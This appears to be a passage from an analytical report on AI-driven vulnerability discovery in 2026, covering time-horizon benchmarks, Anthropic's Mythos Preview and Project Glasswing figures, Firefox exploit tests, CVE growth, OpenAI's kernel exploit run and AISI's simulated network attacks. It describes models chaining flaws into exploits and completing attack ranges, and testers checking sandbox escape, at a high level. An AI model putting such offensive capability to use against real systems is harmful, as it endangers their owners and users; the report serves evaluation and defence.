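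Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the day after METR's update, that such horizons badly overstate what models can do in practice. He compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons are extrapolated from a general capability index, and some real tasks may be impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, and METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

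Naam's figures concern research and engineering, and no one has published a similar comparison for security work. Security tests are also tidier than real security work, because a puzzle has a known solution and a hidden string that proves success. AISI cautions that its results do not show how models would perform against defended systems.

### Long tasks and the search for flaws

A cyber horizon covers much more than finding vulnerabilities. About two-thirds of Peters's tasks consist of writing or completing terminal commands. AISI's tasks include cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A model could get much better at these tasks and raise its horizon without getting any better at finding flaws in a large codebase.

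The measure also leaves out work that is long only because there is a lot of it, and much of the search for vulnerabilities is like that. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. It treats solving a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and says the same of looking for needles in a ten-million-word haystack. An auditor might need months to read a whole operating system, but Carlini and colleagues could give each file to a separate copy of the model. If a flaw takes an hour to recognise once someone is reading the right file, a model with a one-hour horizon may be good enough to find it.

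A low success rate is also less of an obstacle if someone can pay for many attempts and check the results. On the example curve, a model with a six-minute horizon completes an eight-hour task about 1.2% of the time, so it has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. OpenAI's o3 found a new flaw in the Linux kernel for Heelan over the course of 100 runs. It was among the models in Peters's study, where the best horizon was six minutes.

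## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, February to mid 2026

Before 2026, published reports of vulnerabilities found by language models described single flaws or dozens. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 500 at once. On 7 April, it announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. By November, Anthropic's models had identified about 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them.

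### Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day, found the 500 flaws. Anthropic described them all as high-severity. According to The Hacker News (2026), they were in open-source libraries such as Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files. The model had Python, debuggers and fuzzers but no special instructions. People, some of them Anthropic staff, validated every flaw, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

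Anthropic also worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025.

Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic reported 112 bugs to Mozilla, all of them genuine. If the 22 vulnerabilities came from those reports, only about one bug in five was a vulnerability, and one in eight was a serious one. A system can therefore raise no false alarms and still report mostly bugs of little use to an attacker.

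### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic worried mainly that the model could exploit the flaws it found. Opus 4.6 almost never built an exploit without help. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Cheng and colleagues call this ability a primary reason for the cautious release. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic stated that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

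Anthropic first gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, including Cloudflare and Cisco, and open-source projects could apply through the Linux Foundation. Anthropic monitored the partners' use but did not block requests, since legitimate defenders also need to build exploits. In June it added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It released the next model as Mythos 5 and as Fable 5, a general-use version with additional safeguards.

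### How the search worked

Mythos Preview rated files from 1 to 5 to set the search order, and each copy of the model then searched one file. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles logins or data from the internet gets a 5. The model then filtered its reports, and security contractors checked the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

One result was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let anyone crash a machine over the network. The code didn't check one end of a range of numbers. This omission was normally harmless, but a number far enough out of range caused an arithmetic overflow, and the code then treated it as both below one limit and above a higher one. The search that found the flaw took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

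The model also found logic flaws, such as ways to bypass a login, but Carlini and colleagues could confirm these far less reliably than memory errors.

In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and built an exploit that gave complete control of a file server, with no human help after the initial request. Carlini and colleagues argue that unknown flaws make a fair test because a model cannot have memorised them. The blog flyingpenguin disagrees in *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*. FreeBSD's code shares an ancestor with code from MIT, which fixed the same flaw in 2007, and the blog argues that Mythos Preview simply retrieved that fix from its training data. The old fix may well have helped, but the model still had to identify that FreeBSD lacked it, which people had failed to do for 17 years. Looking for known mistakes in related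 code is also a standard method, which Google's Big Sleep used on SQLite.

### Exploits for Firefox

Anthropic's best-known comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tested whether each could turn crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

According to the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 groups and gave the model five attempts per group, or 250 in total. A full success meant copying a secret file, which the browser's JavaScript engine should never allow. The engine ran without the browser's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits would not have worked against an ordinary user's browser.

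Nearly all the successful attempts used the same two bugs, whichever group they started from. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those two. *Section 3*, a web version of the system card's chapter on cybersecurity, gives the values from its charts:

| Result | All bugs | Without the two best bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, full exploit | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Mythos Preview, full exploit or partial control | 84.0% | 85.2% |
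| Opus 4.6, full exploit or partial control | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, full exploit or partial control | 4.4% | 12.0% |

Full exploits fell from 181 to about 11. Critics such as flyingpenguin, in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, object that the headline figure rests on two bugs. They are right that the figure is a poor measure of how many different flaws the model can exploit. Across both tests, Mythos Preview built exploits from four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 from one. But Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available and almost always failed to exploit them, so the difference in skill was large.

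Mythos Preview also had limits. On Linux, it built nearly a dozen exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, each by chaining two to four flaws. But after several thousand scans, Carlini and colleagues had no working exploit for any of the Linux flaws reachable over a network. Outside testers reported that the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

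### What the Glasswing figures count

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The figure mainly covers the partners' own software, and Anthropic has not published a list of the flaws or the share that people confirmed. Cloudflare alone reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

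Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects is separate and better documented. In May, its dashboard listed 1,596 disclosed flaws in 281 projects and 97 patched flaws, according to a message on the Openwall mailing list. The table compares the May dashboard with the November one.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
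| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produced, before anyone checked it. "Confirmed" includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Most of the 1,596 disclosed flaws were unconfirmed, since 71% went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for the raw findings. The November figures also cover other Claude models, and Anthropic has removed many duplicates from the counts.

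The severity of the flaws is less certain than their existence. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its candidates as high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were in fact high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62% to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection is right only if the same share of the unreviewed candidates is high or critical, which is doubtful because Anthropic sends the most severe ones for review first.

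Maintainers gave the flaws even lower severity ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers'. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in May. Most maintainers were still within the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, some had probably issued fixes without an announcement, and many were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

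By November, the flaws reported in May were more than five months old, so the first reason no longer applied to them. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Between the two dates, Anthropic's models added about 90 candidates a day, while maintainers patched about three. Companies that repair their own code can patch it much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

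### Mozilla's 271 flaws

Mozilla said that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview, in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). That is about twelve times the 22 that Opus 4.6 found for Firefox 148. Mozilla also counted 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 31 a year earlier.

Many of the 271 flaws were probably minor. The official advisory for Firefox 150 lists more than 40 CVEs and credits Claude with only three, as SecurityWeek pointed out in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*. More than three were important, though, because Mozilla often groups several memory errors under one CVE. Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws, so the new part was how many the model found in a short time.

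Mythos Preview seems to account for only part of the increase in monthly fixes. Even if all 271 flaws are among the 423 fixes, about 150 fixes remain, nearly five times the total of a year earlier. Some of these may come from later use of Mythos Preview. But Mozilla's team had been searching "around the clock" with several AI models since February, and a search on that scale would have found more flaws with any good model.

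### The dispute over curl

Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator, reported a less impressive result in his blog posts *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* and *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Anthropic's programme had offered him access, but he never received it. Instead, someone with access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms about documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more CVEs.

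One in five is far below the 91% that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed. If each report had a 91% chance of being right, at most one of five would be right less than once in 2,000 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A difference in definitions is more plausible. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if the maintainer will not fix it, for example because the project does not promise to protect against it. An outside firm might have accepted some of the reports that Stenberg's team rejected. The person who ran the scan may also have skipped the human review that Anthropic's own reports usually get.

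Stenberg qualified his verdict by noting that this was one scan of one project and that earlier tools had already found the easier bugs. The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false alarms. He considers AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and the reports were better than ever. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, all of low or medium severity and one of them 25 years old. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, they were found in a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. Most of these flaws were presumably already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it, so a single scan missed flaws that many people using various tools found within weeks.

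### Hashes and what they prove

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched less than 1% of the flaws it had found, so outsiders could inspect very few. For some of the unpatched flaws, Carlini and colleagues published hashes, which are short strings calculated from documents. Nobody can recover a document from its hash or construct a different document with the same hash. If Anthropic later publishes a matching document, readers will know that it existed when the hash appeared. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the hash is not evidence of what the document contains.

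They listed hashes of 15 documents describing flaws and exploits in web browsers, operating systems, encryption libraries and a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For flaws reported before the post appeared, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. In July, all 15 documents were still unpublished.

Anthropic has since revealed several flaws that resemble the hashed ones. The clearest case is in the encryption library Botan, where an attacker could pass off a forged certificate as genuine. The April post described one hashed report as a certificate bypass that had become public that day, and OSV's record of CVE-2026-34580 (2026) shows the Botan flaw became public on 7 April. Two other revealed flaws also fit descriptions in the post, one in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, and one that lets a local user take control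 of FreeBSD.

None of these is a confirmed match. The dashboard uses a different, longer type of hash, and its entries do not refer to the original 15. The listed dates also do not establish when the hashes were made. Anthropic says on the dashboard that commitment dates come from its records and may be earlier than the hash. *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, Anthropic's page for the Botan flaw, gives a commitment date of 28 March, but the hashed document contains a creation date of 14 May, so the hash cannot be older than that. The flaw had been public for five weeks by then, so this hash cannot show that Anthropic knew about it before it became public.

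Fixes and advisories from maintainers are better evidence. In April VulnCheck found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly linked to Glasswing. By November the dashboard listed more than 90 public CVEs, including some in important software such as the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the Nginx web server. Anthropic's models had found many real flaws, but outsiders still could not check most of the total.

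In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had argued in *Claude Mythos*, in reply to such doubts, that a false claim would quickly have backfired because some of the world's largest technology companies were using the model. His argument is a good reason to believe that Mythos Preview was useful to those companies, but a much weaker reason to accept any particular total of vulnerabilities found.

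Garrity checked the public ledger in September and found further problems. The ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. The two counts should have agreed, or Anthropic should have explained the difference. Maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 entries, more than the 202 marked as fixed, which led Garrity to question its claimed accuracy. But the withdrawals are weak evidence of inaccuracy, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the text and calculates a new hash.

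### A better model or a bigger search

Glasswing gave its partners a new model, usage credits and a strong reason to search all their code at once. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but this comparison cannot separate the model's effect from that of everything else that changed.

Anthropic's internal tests come closer because they keep the number of attempts fixed. In one test, a model runs once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next.

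| Severity of crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Level 3 | 1 | A handful at levels 3 and 4 |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes, and it was much better at turning them into something serious. It did not get more runs, though it may have used more compute per run.

The number of flaws found in Firefox rose twelvefold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If the better model more than doubled the number, as it did in this test, the remaining factor of roughly five came from a longer search, more people or a looser definition of a vulnerability. The model's share could be larger, because the search with Opus 4.6 had already removed some of the easier bugs and a better model may have a greater advantage on code as well tested as Firefox's. In curl, many searchers found far more flaws than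 one Mythos scan did, which also suggests that effort matters a great deal.

For exploits, the model itself accounts for much more of the change. In the Firefox test, both models started from the same crashes and worked without help from partners or extra staff. Mythos Preview built a full exploit in nearly three-quarters of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred. In tests outside Anthropic, Mythos Preview also far outperformed Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym and was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

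## The rise in published vulnerabilities in 2026

The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities provides a count that no AI company controls. The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities per month more than doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. AI clearly contributed, but the count also depends on how many people are searching, how quickly maintainers can process reports, and what each project considers worth an entry.

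### How a flaw becomes a CVE

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers. If they accept the report, a CVE Numbering Authority gives the flaw a number and publishes a record that describes it and lists the affected versions. Several hundred organisations have this role, most of them companies or open-source projects that number the flaws in their own products.

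Severity is scored separately, usually on the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and takes into account, for example, whether an attacker needs an account on the machine. Scores of 9 and above are "critical". The numbering authority can supply a score, and the US National Vulnerability Database can add its own, so one flaw may have two different scores or none.

Projects also differ in how many CVE numbers they assign. Mozilla often groups several flaws under one CVE. Since becoming a numbering authority in February 2024, the Linux kernel's developers have assigned a CVE to almost every fix that might matter for security, whether or not anyone could exploit the flaw. Kernel CVEs rose from a few hundred a year to thousands because of this rule, not because of AI.

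The catalogue was already growing before the surge, from about 18,300 new entries in 2020 to 40,000 in 2024 and 48,200 in 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites a CISA figure that annual submissions increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The yearly totals suggest that they rose *to* 263% of the 2020 level, an increase of 163%. In the first three months of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, submissions were a third higher than a year earlier.

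If the catalogue grew by 20% in 2026, as it did in 2025, it would gain about 58,000 entries. Experts project 96,000, according to Greig, which is about 38,000 more than that growth rate would produce.

### Google's analysis

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) and The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) report the main figures.

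| Monthly figure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 131 (January 2026) | 350 (August 2026) |
| Vulnerabilities exploited by attackers | 10.5 (2025 average) | 18 (2026 average) |
| Of these, zero-days | 8 (2025 average) | 11 (2026 average) |

The rise in disclosures corresponds to a doubling time of 6.4 months, or growth of about 11% a month. But disclosures grew by only 2.5% in August, from 10,477 in July. The projection of 96,000 for the year also assumes no further growth. CISA had counted 67,000 new CVEs by late September, so reaching 96,000 would take about 9,000 a month for the rest of the year, somewhat fewer than in August.

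Google calls a flaw high-risk if attackers could exploit it reliably and on a wide scale, with a direct effect on security. High-risk flaws made up 2.6% of disclosures in January and 3.3% in August. By Google's ratings, then, the increase in disclosures included serious flaws as well as trivial ones.

The exploitation figures count distinct flaws that attackers used, not attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Flaws first exploited after a patch was public rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, a larger increase than for zero-days. Google suggested that attackers may be using AI to study patches and work out how to exploit the flaws they fix. The increase in zero-days depends heavily on August, which had 22. Without August, the 2026 average would be a little over nine a month, close to the 2025 figure.

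Google also compared the flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. The most widely reported difference was in remote code execution, the ability to run commands on someone else's machine from a distance.

| | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

The last row, the remainder after subtracting the two above it, suggests that AI-found flaws were much more often medium risk but no more often high risk. Google thinks the overall pattern largely reflects where researchers point their agents, since they tend to target critical infrastructure rather than scan broadly. A human auditor who examined only login gateways would presumably also find an unusually high share of flaws that allow remote code execution. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about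 whether AI is better than people at finding dangerous flaws in the same code.

It is also hard to know which flaws AI found. News accounts of the analysis do not explain how Google identified them. A CVE record can credit a person or a tool, but the field is optional. OpenSSL, for example, credited no software for the 12 flaws AISLE found. Google acknowledges that public data undercounts AI's discoveries, so some of them are in the comparison group. If those resemble the identified ones, the true difference is larger than 50% against 26%, but it is smaller if companies mainly advertise AI's part in their most impressive finds.

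### A thousand kernel fixes in a month

CVE counts for the Linux kernel are easier to compare over time than those for the whole catalogue, because one team assigns the numbers under one rule. TechSpot (2026) describes a graph by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which the number of CVEs fixed per release averaged about 500 from version 6.9 to 6.19, then climbed to nearly 2,000. The kernel's developers had started assigning CVE numbers to almost every bug fix before version 6.9 came out in May 2024, so that change cannot explain the later rise.

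A new kernel version appears every nine or ten weeks, so 2,000 per release is about 900 a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar figure from Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said in early November that the kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Given the kernel's numbering rule, many of these may be bugs that no attacker could use. The kernel also accounts for only a modest part of the worldwide surge, since its monthly count rose by roughly 700 while total monthly disclosures rose by 5,700.

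### What OpenAI found in the kernel

In mid-October, OpenAI ran an unreleased cybersecurity model on the Linux kernel for 30 hours. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the run validated 948 flaws, generated patches for them, and cost $1.2 million. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) confirms that the flaws are distinct and puts the cost at about $1,280 each.

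Some agents first selected security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach. This narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the Linux kernel, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Agents then looked for flaws in that code, tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine, and tried to develop exploits for those they could trigger. They also wrote patches. Human researchers reviewed each flaw's exploit, patch and proposed severity before OpenAI reported the flaw to the maintainers.

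| Result | Number | Share of candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | 100% |
| Reproduced on a running system | 1,724 | 75% |
| Working exploit that gives full control | 948 | 41% |
| Demonstrated leak of private data | 291 | 13% |
| Reproduced, with neither result | 485 | 21% |

All 948 are local privilege escalations, which let someone who already has an ordinary account take complete control of the machine. An attacker on the internet would first need another way in. The 948 include only flaws with a working exploit, so the count is much stricter than Anthropic's count of candidates or the kernel's own count of CVEs. The 1,724 reproduced flaws would be a better comparison for many other published totals.

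OpenAI's exploits worked on a commonly used version of Linux with its standard defences on. Only 21 of them, or 2%, worked in the more restricted environment of kernelCTF, Google's contest for kernel exploits. That is still close to the 26 that OpenNET says contestants had demonstrated there in all of 2026, counting both human and AI entries.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, adds that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. If that applies to the 948, about 630 were new. "Patched" here means that the model wrote a patch for every flaw, but only the maintainers can put one into the kernel. Some of the fixes may be among the thousand that Horne mentioned, so adding the two figures could count those fixes twice.

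In June OpenAI had reported 24 exploits of this kind from an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The increase from 24 to 948 in about four months gives a doubling time of roughly three weeks, but this is almost meaningless as a measure of the model because OpenAI had built a new pipeline in the meantime and spent over a million dollars on one run.

### "3% of critical bugs"

On 2 November, Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quoted a post on X with an even more dramatic claim: 3% of all "critical" security bugs in recorded history had been found in the previous month. The post also said that the year was on pace for "another ~100,000 bugs", which would add about 26% to the all-time total. Neither the post nor Schneier names a data source, but it can probably be inferred from the numbers.

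The post probably calculated its percentages from the total number of vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue. If 100,000 is 26% of the total, the total is about 385,000. The catalogue held about 309,000 entries at the end of 2025. Adding the 67,000 that CISA had counted by late September and about 10,000 for the following month gives 386,000. One month at August's rate is 10,740 vulnerabilities, or 2.8% of 385,000, which rounds to the post's 3%.

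The 3% figure may not be specific to critical bugs. It could still be true of them if they increased at the same rate as the rest, but even then "in all of recorded history" would be misleading. CVSS had no "critical" category until 2015, so anyone counting critical bugs has either left out the older ones or rescored them.

The annual projection is more plausible. At August's rate, the count would go from 67,000 in late September to about 102,000 by the end of December, slightly above the experts' 96,000. But the 100,000 must refer to the whole of 2026, because adding another 100,000 after October would require 50,000 a month, nearly five times the August figure. The 26% is too low. The post apparently divided the year's additions by a total that already included most of them. Compared with the 309,000 entries at the start of the year, 100,000 is an increase of 32%.

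An average month in 2025 added about 1.4% to the catalogue. The doubling described in the post is real, but comparing it with the catalogue's entire history makes it sound much larger.

### Other reasons for the rise

Many more people are searching for vulnerabilities, partly because AI has made searching cheap. TechSpot reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 recently helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI have paid for very large searches. Some of the increase would have happened even if models had stopped improving in early 2026, because many people had not yet used them on their own code.

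A few vendors can also move the worldwide figure. Google found that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. New kinds of software add to the total too. Google tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI products, over half of them in frameworks for coordinating agents. AI may or may not have found these flaws, and they make up only 2% or 3% of the year's disclosures.

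Duplicates mostly distort the totals that finders publish. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security teams Zellic and V12 found a serious kernel flaw in May, but learned from the maintainers that someone had already fixed it. The catalogue should list such a flaw once, however many people find it. Adding up the totals from Anthropic, OpenAI and the users of GLM-5.3 will count a flaw again for each of them that found it.

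Limits on triage, the work of checking reports and deciding which to fix first, have the opposite effect. According to The Hacker News (2026), the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them by June. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November. When reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, the number of published flaws reflects how many reports they can process, and it can stay high long after discoveries have slowed.

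### Using up the backlog

Many of the flaws found in 2026 were old. The Hacker News mentions one in the web proxy Squid that had existed for 29 years. Old flaws form a backlog, and each can be discovered and fixed only once.

Suppose a program contains 10,000 flaws that a given AI model is able to find. Each scan finds any remaining flaw with probability p. If R flaws remain, then s scans find

R × (1 − (1 − p)^s)

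of them on average. Let p be 5% and let the number of scans double every month. The model never improves, and developers fix every flaw without adding new ones. The last column shows how many flaws would become public if maintainers could process only 1,000 reports a month.

| Month | Scans | Flaws found | Flaws left to find | Flaws published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 9,500 | 500 |
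| 2 | 2 | 926 | 8,574 | 926 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,590 | 6,983 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 2,350 | 4,633 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 16 | 2,594 | 2,039 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 32 | 1,644 | 395 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 64 | 380 | 15 | 1,000 |

For four months, this looks like rapid progress in AI. The number of flaws found each month grows almost fivefold, doubling about every 1.3 months. Extending that curve would give 11,000 finds in month 7, more than the program ever contained. The actual number is 380, even though search effort is 64 times what it was at the start. The published count shows neither the rise nor the fall, because it stays at 1,000 a month until month 10, when there is almost nothing left to find.

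In real software, the decline would be slower and have a long tail, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Developers also keep adding flaws, so the count would eventually settle near the rate at which they add them. Most importantly, a better model can find flaws that its predecessor could not, which can start another surge. A rising count could therefore come from a better model, a bigger search or both, and a falling count would not show that models had become worse.

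The overlap between OpenAI's findings and public discussion gives a rough idea of how much of the backlog other people had already found in one part of the kernel. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked. By the same method, if a third of the flaws OpenAI found had already been discussed publicly, other people had found about a third of the flaws that its model could exploit in that code. This assumes that the two searches were independent. They probably weren't, since everyone tends to find the easy flaws first, so the true share is probably below a third.

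OpenAI also searched only 7% of the kernel. Its agents chose that part because it looked promising, so the remaining code probably has fewer useful flaws per line, but there is thirteen times as much of it. Running the same model again on the same 2.8 million lines, after the maintainers have applied the patches, would measure depletion directly. Running a newer model on the same code with the same budget would then show how much of the next rise came from better AI.

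## AISI's cyber ranges: from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, to test whether AI systems could attack an organisation. This is a more direct test than counting the flaws a system finds, which doesn't show whether it could use them in an attack. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range, in 3 of 10 attempts. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved a harder range, Zero Energy, in all 12 of its attempts.

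### Why AISI tests whole attacks

The tasks behind AISI's time horizons each use a small, self-contained system. A real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A model that does well on single tasks can still fail to complete a whole attack. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks but completed the simulated attack only 30% of the time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that such puzzles are less realistic and complex than real networks and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders use.

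AISI built a route into each of its first two ranges and divided it into steps. It reports how many attempts reach the end and the average number of steps completed. The average gives credit for partial progress but counts every step equally. According to TechInformed, later steps in the first range require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Six extra steps near the end therefore probably represent more progress than six near the start.

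### The first two ranges

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery.

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the end | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
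| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None | Not stated |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not stated |

The results for the newer version of Mythos Preview and the figure for GPT-5.5 come from AISI's May update. The news site gentic.news had earlier reported the GPT-5.5 figure as 2 of 10. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these results don't reliably rank the two models, or even the two versions of Mythos Preview.

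On Cooling Tower, the April version got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

TechInformed reports that four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones by the time government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The best two of these succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 also completed the attack, and it averaged 17 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, averaged 11 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

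Both ranges were easy targets in important ways. The models started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* took a similar view and called for tests with active defenders, though these are much more complex and expensive to run.

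### How far a larger token budget goes

AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones and recorded how many steps they had completed at each point along the way. Models kept making progress as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. Its average of 22 steps therefore depends on that limit, and it would have scored lower with 10 million tokens.

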